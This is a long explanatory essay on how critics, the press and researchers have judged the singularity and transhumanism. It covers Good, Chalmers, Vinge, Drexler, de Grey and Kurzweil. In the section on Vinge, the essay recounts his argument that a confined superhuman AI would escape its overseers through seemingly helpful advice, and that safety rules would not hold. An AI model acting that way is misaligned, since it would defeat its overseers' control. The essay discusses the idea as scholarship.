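# The singularity and transhumanism as speculation or science: how critics, the press and researchers have judged them

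## What the singularity and transhumanism claim

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-accelerating technological progress, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), breaks the continuity of human history. Transhumanism is a movement whose supporters believe that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed mental capacity. A person can accept the singularity as a forecast without supporting transhumanism as a programme, or the reverse. Many writers have promoted both, though, and critics have often dismissed both as "speculative".

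Advocates of the singularity used the word "speculation" before critics did. The British statistician I. J. Good put it in the title of the founding paper, Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later gave the idea its most careful defence, called his own discussion "necessarily" speculative in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, and guessed that the idea's speculative nature had put academics off the subject.

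### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people do. Chalmers reasons that if people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

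Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the paper was not mainly a warning. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that has proved much more accurate than the date. The idea is a little older than the paper. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's version to 1959 and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to take control at some stage.

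Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is what other writers call superintelligence. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
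2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will to go on, or deliberate prevention. His time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades.

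Chalmers supported the first premise with an argument from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be AI. Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a mind without having one. Chalmers replies that the argument depends only on behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

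The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, which Good's reasoning doesn't establish on its own. Suppose the first machine scores 110 on a scale where its human designers score 100, and each successor adds half the previous gain, scoring 115, then 117.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but no machine ever passes 120. To get from "better" to "far better", an advocate needs a further assumption about whether the gains shrink or grow. Later critics, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, challenge that assumption.

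### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The essay that spread the term was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it he forecast that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising something similar for the previous thirty years. So that his deadline could not keep moving, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

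Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might develop it; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; interfaces between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on that curve. He thought the software would probably take "lots of false starts", so he expected thinking machines only once hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

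Vinge was far gloomier than Good about control. He thought it impractical to confine a superhuman machine, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Sooner or later the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that incidentally allowed them to escape. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour the dangerous model. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He also thought no government could stop the process, since a country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

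A less famous passage of the essay describes how the forecast might fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could leave the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the complex design work behind it. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge therefore named an outcome that would count against his forecast, which many later forecasters did not do.

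### Transhumanism and its projects

Vinge's last two routes, through interfaces and through biology, involve changing people, which is the subject of transhumanism. Transhumanism did not originally involve computers. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", where he proposed that the human species could transcend itself if it wished, chiefly by studying human possibilities and creating the social conditions for them. Around 1990, the philosopher Max More gave the word a technological meaning. His later definition, given in Thomas (2024), *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, is the study of the promises and dangers of technologies that will let people "overcome fundamental human limitations", and of the ethics of using them. Thomas thinks this definition understates the faith involved, since anyone who concluded that the dangers outweigh the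 benefits would hardly count as a transhumanist.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long based at Oxford, helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and brought transhumanism into academic philosophy. Thomas credits him with a strict test, under which a human counts as transhuman only with at least one capacity that significantly exceeds all current human capabilities. Nobody meets that standard yet, but a looser one would include everyone, since average life expectancy has doubled in the last few centuries and anyone with a phone can look up more than a medieval scholar could.

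Life extension is the oldest of the movement's projects. Some advocates, such as the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, hope to achieve it through biotechnology, and others through digital technology. Enhancement covers attempts to improve human abilities, for instance through genetic engineering, drugs or brain-to-computer interfaces. Mind uploading means transferring a person's identity from the brain to a computer. It would require the same brain emulation that Chalmers used in his first premise. Uploading also depends on whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, but the singularity argument does not.

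Success is much easier to measure for some of these projects than for others. Thomas points out that age is highly quantifiable, that intelligence is measured only by disputed IQ tests, and that wellbeing, which transhumanists also promise to increase, is even vaguer.

### A quantity, its growth and a break

The singularity itself raises the same measurement problem. Chalmers distinguished a loose sense of the word (technological change so fast that its results are unpredictable), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and the sense he preferred, which is Good's loop. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, people have used the term inconsistently and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

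*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) adopts a definition with three parts: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. In Good's version, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and the discontinuity comes when human fate depends on machines far more capable than people. Critics can attack any part separately. For example, there may be no single property called intelligence whose growth could be measured, a possibility that Chalmers acknowledged but set aside for the sake of argument.

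"Accelerating" hides a distinction that matters a great deal. Under exponential growth, a quantity *I* that starts at *I₀* and doubles every *d* months follows

*I(t) = I₀ × 2^(t/d)*

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, and the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad notes that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent annual growth, and twenty years with a doubling every two years.

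Hyperbolic growth does. Its simplest form is

*I(t) = I₀ / (1 − t/T)*

where *T* is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. An exponential quantity grows at a speed proportional to its size, but this one grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Let *T* be 18 months. The quantity doubles when 1 − *t/T* equals one half, at 9 months. It doubles again after 4.5 months more, and again after another 2.25. It passes a thousand times its starting value when 1 − *t/T* equals 0.001, at 17.98 months, which is roughly thirteen hours before the end. The table sets this beside an exponential curve with the same first doubling.

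| Months elapsed | Exponential (doubles every 9 months) | Hyperbolic (*T* = 18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 13.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 15.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 17.98 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 18 | 4 | no finite value |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first nine months, but the exponential curve takes about seven and a half years to reach its own thousandfold increase.

Singularity writers have often meant the hyperbolic kind. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young singularity enthusiast, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines with human-level intelligence do the work, their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then six months, three months and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so this "speed explosion" is the hyperbola above with *T* set at four years. Thorstad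 reports a similar curve from Bostrom's 2014 model, which doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

Chalmers acknowledges that no physical quantity of this sort goes to infinity. He argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so growth could continue a very long way before reaching them. The dispute is therefore over how long the formula would hold, not over the infinity at its end.

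### Four complaints in one word

Eden, Moor and colleagues wrote on the web page for *The Singularity Hypothesis*, the 2012 essay collection they edited, that a "plethora of speculative forecasts" casts doubt on the field's scientific rigour. The remark is fair, but "speculative" can refer to at least four different complaints, and an answer to one often doesn't address the others.

Sometimes the critic means that there are no data. Good (1962) reasoned that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. Nobody had built the first machine, so nobody knew what any of them would cost. To answer this criticism, researchers have to find a quantity they can measure in existing machines and record how it changes with money and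 effort.

Measurement cannot test a claim that no result could refute. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". If it fails to arrive, a believer can always say that it could not happen after all, or that it is merely late. To make such a claim testable, its author has to state which observation would count against it, and by when. Vinge did this elsewhere in the same essay, where he gave 2030 as a limit and levelling hardware curves as evidence against a singularity. Chalmers also saw the danger, and refused to define a "defeater" as anything that prevents a singularity, because his conclusion would then be close to trivial. Still, if a forecast allows centuries for the event, none of its first readers will live long enough to see whether it fails.

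A forecast can use good data and give a firm date but still extend a trend too far. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Population did grow rapidly, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion by 1975, but the growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. More population figures from before 1960 would only have made the modellers more confident in the wrong curve. They needed a reason to think that the causes of the growth would keep operating outside the observed range. Vinge's forecast is open to the same objection, since he went from a trend in hardware to a conclusion about minds. Chalmers doubted that step because he thought the biggest bottleneck was software.

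The remaining complaint is about the motives of the people making the claims. Thomas argues that transhumanists revere technology as an instrument, and that this attitude reflects the capitalist system in which the technology is emerging. He also places their hopes in a tradition going back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose king searches for immortality. Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, conceded something close to this in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he described the future as a "projection screen for our hopes and fears". Even if people believe in uploading because they are afraid to die, that doesn't make brain emulation less feasible. Suspect motives are a good reason to distrust a claim that rests on its author's word, but people with no stake in the result should still check the argument or repeat the measurement.

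### What a frame is

Most people meet these claims in the press, where a reporter has already chosen what to emphasize. Media researchers call this framing. The political scientist Robert Entman defined it in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame therefore suggests to readers what kind of problem they face and who should deal with it, even if every statement in it is true.

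Omitting one condition from Good's best-known passage can change what readers take from it. Vinge includes the closing condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers, who goes on to discuss the dangers at length, ends the quotation just before that condition. Both quotations are accurate, but a reader who saw only the shorter one would learn of a remarkable invention and miss the problem of controlling it. The description of the speaker matters in the same way. A newspaper could accurately introduce Vinge as a science-fiction writer or as a mathematician who spoke at a NASA symposium, but only the first description would lead readers to expect a story before they reached the argument.

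## Nanotechnology and ageing research: the first disputes over evidence, 1986–2006

In two early disputes, working scientists examined transhumanist proposals in technical detail. In the first, a Nobel laureate in chemistry told K. Eric Drexler that the molecular machines he proposed could not exist. In the second, a magazine offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that Aubrey de Grey's plan to repair ageing bodies did not deserve discussion. A few months later, 28 researchers rejected the plan in a scientific journal. No experiment settled either dispute, because nobody had built the machines or developed the therapies.

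### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. In a passage reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he wrote that every technology from flint tools to silicon chips had handled atoms in bulk. He expected a new technology to handle them individually, using a device he called an assembler. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random motion to bring them together. An assembler would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis.

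Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, quotes the boldest version of the claim, that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". But Drexler also says, in a line quoted in the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". He still expected them to bring pollution-free manufacturing, the settlement of the solar system and something close to immortality.

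Assemblers would also build more assemblers. Drexler pointed out that they would need raw materials, energy and a tape of instructions to do it. In his worked example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so ten hours allow 36 doublings and produce about 69 billion replicators. He calculated correctly that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if their supplies lasted, but noted that they would run out of chemicals long before then. Runaway replication became known as "grey goo".

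Drexler could not build an assembler, and he called his method exploratory engineering, which means analysing designs that known physics permits but nobody can yet make. One of his examples was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. A book review on the website Fourmilab explains that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines or the fuel tanks, but could show that no physical law ruled the rocket out. His formula is

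*Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)*

where *Δv* is the speed the rocket gains, *vₑ* the speed of its exhaust, and *m₀* and *m₁* its mass before and after burning its fuel. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and a low orbit requires about 7.8. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the rocket must therefore weigh 5.9 times as much full as empty, so about 83 per cent of it is propellant. An engineer can tell from this number that the rocket is difficult but not absurd.

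Drexler did similar calculations for molecular bearings, motors and reaction sites in *Nanosystems* (1992), which was based on his doctoral thesis. Critics can check them for errors, but a correct calculation shows only that physics allows a design, not that anyone will find a way to build it, or when. The comparison with Tsiolkovsky is also flattering, since people remember him because rockets worked. And his formula needs only a few quantities, whereas the outcome at a reaction site depends on how dozens of atoms interact.

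### Joy's warning

Many people first heard of assemblers as a threat. In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Only governments had built nuclear weapons, because they require rare materials and enormous projects. Joy thought the new technologies would depend mainly on knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals. Unlike bombs, the products of these technologies might also copy themselves. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, and he cited the history of the atomic scientists to argue that they should decide early.

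Drexler had given the same warning in 1986, in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought assemblers were inevitable, so the United States and its allies had to develop them first. Joy's readers could choose between the two policies without asking whether an assembler was possible. They were probably also less likely to ask because they would expect Joy, as a chief scientist, to know which machines can be built.

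The alarm worried scientists who needed public money for more ordinary nanotechnology, such as new materials. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, names Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* as two notable ways the darker ideas reached the public. Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, believed such talk threatened support for the field. But politicians also liked the more ambitious ideas. According to a commentary in The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, not "stain-free nano-pants".

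### Smalley's fingers

Smalley said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. In 2001, however, he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible. He thought a machine must control every atom near the reaction site to steer a reaction, and that each atom would need its own manipulator. Because the manipulators are also made of atoms, he argued, they could not all fit ("fat fingers"). The atoms being moved would also bond to the manipulators and not come off ("sticky fingers"). The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that placing every atom would require "magic fingers".

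Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. He said that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what an assembler could make. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so an assembler that relied on them couldn't make anything unstable in water. Living things can't make steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler wanted to do without water, he would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

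In his reply, Drexler dropped the biological comparison and described a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices but no enzymes or free-roaming robots. Molecules would meet only where the machinery brought them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that well-chosen steps could run a million times a second with the reliability of a computer's switches. Engineers would begin with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, and use those to build machines with more control.

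Smalley made his best objection in his last letter. Reacting molecules don't simply move towards each other in a straight line, because all their atoms shift and turn at once. A robot arm that pushes two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that engineers could choose a different reaction whenever one failed, but Smalley suspected that very few would work.

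Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley was also wrong about water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but none who would endorse that argument. The short list of reactions was a more serious problem. Chemists could have investigated it by trying the reactions one at a time, but Drexler answered with calculations that, he said, had withstood ten years of scrutiny. A calculation's survival is weak evidence if few people try to refute it. Smalley made a similar mistake when he took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea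 could not work.

Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school pupils near Houston. He had read thirty of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The pupils' fear was a good reason to explain the science to them, but it had no bearing on whether an assembler could work. In a later edition of his book, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, and blamed public misreading of his writing about replicators. If he was right, the dispute discouraged experiments that could have resolved it.

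### Jones and the jostling of molecules

Richard Jones, a British physicist, raised different objections in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). He agreed that nanomachines are possible, since every living cell is full of them, but argued that the rigid parts Drexler borrowed from ordinary engineering don't suit the physics at that scale. In warm water, molecules constantly knock a tiny machine about, the water is effectively syrupy, and surfaces cling strongly to each other. Cells make use of these conditions, with proteins that fold by themselves and molecular motors that work by changing shape as they are jostled. Jones later brought his criticisms to a wider audience in a 2008 special report on the singularity by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

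A short calculation shows how much the jostling matters. Heat makes any part wobble around its resting position by a typical distance of

*σ = √(kT/s)*

where *kT* is the thermal energy, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and *s* is the stiffness of the part. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, it wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. With a stiffness of 0.1, it wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, and it could not reliably choose between neighbouring atoms.

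Drexler knew this, so his designs use stiff, diamond-like materials inside a sealed vacuum. Jones doubted this was enough. He pointed out that the surface atoms of very small structures may rearrange themselves, that friction might be far higher than Drexler assumed, and that a machine which works only in a perfect vacuum must still take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules. He therefore thought engineers would get further by imitating biology. He listed problems that Drexler's supporters would have to solve by simulation and experiment but, unlike Smalley, did not claim to have shown that assemblers are impossible.

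Researchers have since demonstrated parts of both approaches. In 2003, a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back by mechanical contact alone, but in a vacuum and at about −195 °C. A decade later, chemists in Manchester made a molecular machine that travels along a thread and joins amino acids in a set order. It works in liquid, as Jones would have expected, but very slowly. No laboratory is known to have built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sided with Drexler on the day the two men's letters appeared. His article *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) forecast that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease "by the 2020s", but it has not done so more than halfway through that decade.

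### De Grey's seven repairs

Researchers on ageing had more to measure than Drexler's critics did, because they could treat mice and measure how long they lived. Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training who worked in the genetics department at Cambridge, set out his programme in *Time to talk SENS* (de Grey and colleagues, 2002). SENS stands for Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, where "negligible senescence" means that the risk of death hardly rises with age. In de Grey's account of ageing, the body's normal chemistry causes damage, some of which accumulates and eventually causes disease. He argued that the chemistry is too complicated to redesign, so doctors should leave it alone and periodically repair the damage.

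He first listed nine kinds of damage and later merged them into seven.

| Damage | Main repair de Grey proposed |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body doesn't replace them | Stem cells and growth factors |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Deleting the genes that cancers need to keep dividing |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, the cell's power plants | Backup copies of the mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
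| Worn-out ("senescent") cells stay in the body | Killing them selectively |
| Waste builds up inside cells | Enzymes borrowed from microbes |
| Waste builds up between cells | Vaccines that prompt the immune system to clear it |
| Proteins outside cells become chained together and stiffen tissue | Drugs that break the links |

De Grey thought the first treatments, though imperfect, might add about thirty healthy years. Researchers would improve the treatments during that time, so patients could come back for a better repair before the first one wore off. He called this longevity escape velocity. If research adds more than one year of life expectancy in each calendar year, a patient's expected date of death keeps getting further away. On that basis, he wrote in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) that many people then alive might have "four-digit lifespans".

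This conclusion depends on claims that are not equally easy to test. Doctors can test whether a drug removes senescent cells. It is much harder to show that the list of seven types of damage is complete, which it must be for the repairs to stop people ageing. Escape velocity is an extrapolation about how fast medical research will advance, and no mouse experiment in 2005 could have tested it.

In *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress*, published in *EMBO Reports* in July 2005, de Grey (2005) complained that his colleagues' reluctance to argue in public was causing deaths. Warner, Anderson and colleagues (2005), 28 researchers in all, replied in the same journal that November with *Science fact and the SENS agenda*. They called each of his proposals exceptionally optimistic and wrote that the idea of reversing ageing within a lifetime by this programme "commands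 no respect at all" among informed scientists. Many of them were trying to slow ageing themselves, and they objected to his certainty and timetable rather than his goal. According to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, they also accused de Grey of seriously harming their field. Soon afterwards, Warner debated de Grey at a meeting of American gerontologists, and by the end he had invited him to write up his talk for publication.

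### The $20,000 question

*Technology Review*, a magazine affiliated with MIT, had already tried to make the argument public. Its profile of de Grey was its most widely read story of 2005, but its editor, Jason Pontin, could not find a biologist willing to criticise de Grey in public. In his announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* (2005), Pontin suggested that biologists might think SENS too silly to spend time on, or might be dismissing it without having read the details. To find out which, he offered $20,000 to a molecular biologist who could persuade independent judges that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to create, agreed to pay half.

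The wording put the burden of proof on the critics. De Grey didn't have to show that any of his treatments worked, and a critic couldn't win just by showing that they probably wouldn't. Pontin later assembled five judges, none of them a specialist in ageing: the geneticist Craig Venter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the former Microsoft technology chief Nathan Myhrvold, and two company founders, Anita Goel and Vikram Kumar.

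Five entries arrived, and three met the rules. The strongest was *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, by Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues. Part of their criticism concerned de Grey's proposal to prevent cancer by deleting the genes that rebuild telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. They pointed out that doctors would have to delete several genes in trillions of cells, and that the best methods fell short by many orders of magnitude. They also cited experiments on mice bred without a working version of the rebuilding enzyme. Once their telomeres had shrunk to human length, these mice developed more cancers of certain types and died younger. The experiments did not test de Grey's full plan, which included regular infusions of fresh stem cells to replace tissue before its telomeres ran out, but they did show that deleting the genes without the infusions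 would be dangerous.

The rest of the entry listed twenty warning signs of pseudoscience in plans to extend life. Some signs, such as an aggressive timeline or reliance on a technology that doesn't exist, concern the plan, while others, such as a lack of training or a habit of belittling opponents, concern its author. The team then declared that any claim of a cure for human ageing was, for the time being, pseudoscience. That definition is too broad because it treats an untested proposal the same way as one that contradicts the evidence.

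The judges announced in July 2006 that no entry had succeeded, as Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say* reports. Myhrvold wrote for the panel that SENS occupied "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He added that he would personally be surprised if most of de Grey's claims proved correct. Venter wrote that the critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that its proponents "have not made a compelling case for it". Brooks thought that Estep's team had misunderstood engineering. The magazine paid the team its $10,000 half of the prize for a careful effort, but the Methuselah Foundation refused to pay the other half, arguing that the critics had lost.

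The winners of the half-prize protested in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (Estep 2006) that the judges knew little about ageing and had ignored the charge of misrepresentation, which all three entries made. In one checkable example, de Grey had cited a study of mice as evidence that a certain kind of genetic change slows down with age. Estep's team replied that this was true only of the mutant mice in the study, and that the change kept increasing in the normal mice, which made up most of the data. The team also admitted that it had not tried to prove SENS wrong, because that is extremely hard to do with an untested plan. This explains much of the result, since the team had set out to show that SENS was pseudoscience, while the judges wanted to know whether it was certainly worthless.

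The verdict therefore established very little about ageing. Five intelligent outsiders had decided that SENS deserved debate, not that it would work, that its list of damage was complete or that its dates were realistic. Newspapers and advocates still used the verdict. Live Science led with the finding that SENS was not quite science, while The Week's *Mr. Immortality*, reprinting a *Washington Post* profile, used the prize as evidence that de Grey was "not nuts". De Grey, commenting in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, emphasised that an eminent panel had rejected all three submissions.

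### Ageing research since the verdict

Biologists have since taken up parts of the SENS list without accepting the whole programme. Researchers now routinely study drugs that kill senescent cells. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, describes such treatment as one of the most promising routes to a longer life, and in the same passage notes that many scientists dismiss SENS as science fiction. Mainstream researchers mostly organise their work around a rival list, the "hallmarks of aging". To count as a hallmark, a process must appear in normal ageing, speed up ageing when experimenters make it worse, and slow ageing when they improve it. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025), in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, find that supporters of SENS ask for less evidence and rarely insist on knowing how a treatment works.

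The results in animals are substantial. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, reports that silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan and that resetting the chemical marks on DNA has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. Results in people are much more limited. According to *Antiaging Strategies and Remedies*, a 2024 review, most of this research still doesn't involve human subjects, and much remains unknown about how to prevent or reverse ageing. No treatment has been shown to reverse ageing in a person as a whole.

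In a description of SENS that Estep's team quoted in 2006, de Grey said that every part should be fully working in mice within ten years, and that getting them to work in people might take only ten more. Counting from 2006, his forecasts were for 2016 in mice and 2026 in people, and neither has come true. Elsewhere he had said that the first date depended on adequate funding, and García-Barranquero and Pérez-González note that when the evidence for a treatment is weak, SENS supporters often blame a shortage of money rather than a fault in the theory. De Grey never had the budget he asked for, so the missed dates are stronger evidence against his timetable than against the proposed repairs.

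## Kurzweil's growth curves and their critics, 1999–2013

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had sided with Drexler, thought he could predict when future advances would come from existing measurements, whereas de Grey's dates depended on experiments that nobody had yet done. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil charted a century of falling computing costs and extended the curve. The two forecasts that made him famous, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), are that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

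### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that every evolutionary process speeds up, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He saw technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expected it to speed up too.

Kurzweil's best evidence concerns computers. He took 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and worked out how many instructions per second $1,000 would have bought in each, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth forms a straight line, but the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The earliest machines used electromechanical parts, and later ones used relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated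 circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

Kurzweil explained the curve with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that

*V = c₁ × W* and *dW/dt = c₂ × V*

In Kurzweil's model, machines improve in proportion to what engineers know, and better machines help engineers learn proportionally faster. Knowledge and machine performance therefore both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds rising spending on computers, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

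The model's result depends on its first equation. If knowledge (*W*) gets harder to use as it accumulates, so that computing power (*V*) rises only with the square root of *W*, the same model makes computing power grow linearly. Kurzweil considered his version conservative because good ideas often multiply each other's effects, and a century of data on computers fit it.

Kurzweil had much weaker grounds for applying the law to all of technology. He thought that the rate of progress in general was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. But nobody can check the doubling without a way to measure a year of progress, and no such measure exists.

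### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity on a calculation about hardware. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend a billion times as much, about $1 trillion, on computing each year. Each year's new computers would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

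By the same arithmetic, new computers would match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil declined to call that the singularity because it was not yet a "profound expansion" of intelligence. His date of 2045 depends on new computers reaching a billion times that capacity, a multiple he chose rather than derived from his data. He also acknowledged that his curve never becomes infinite, and that the singularity would look like a break in history only to people with today's minds.

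Kurzweil was not worried about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, computers would need ten more doublings, which would take only ten years at one doubling a year. This is correct as long as computing power keeps doubling at that rate.

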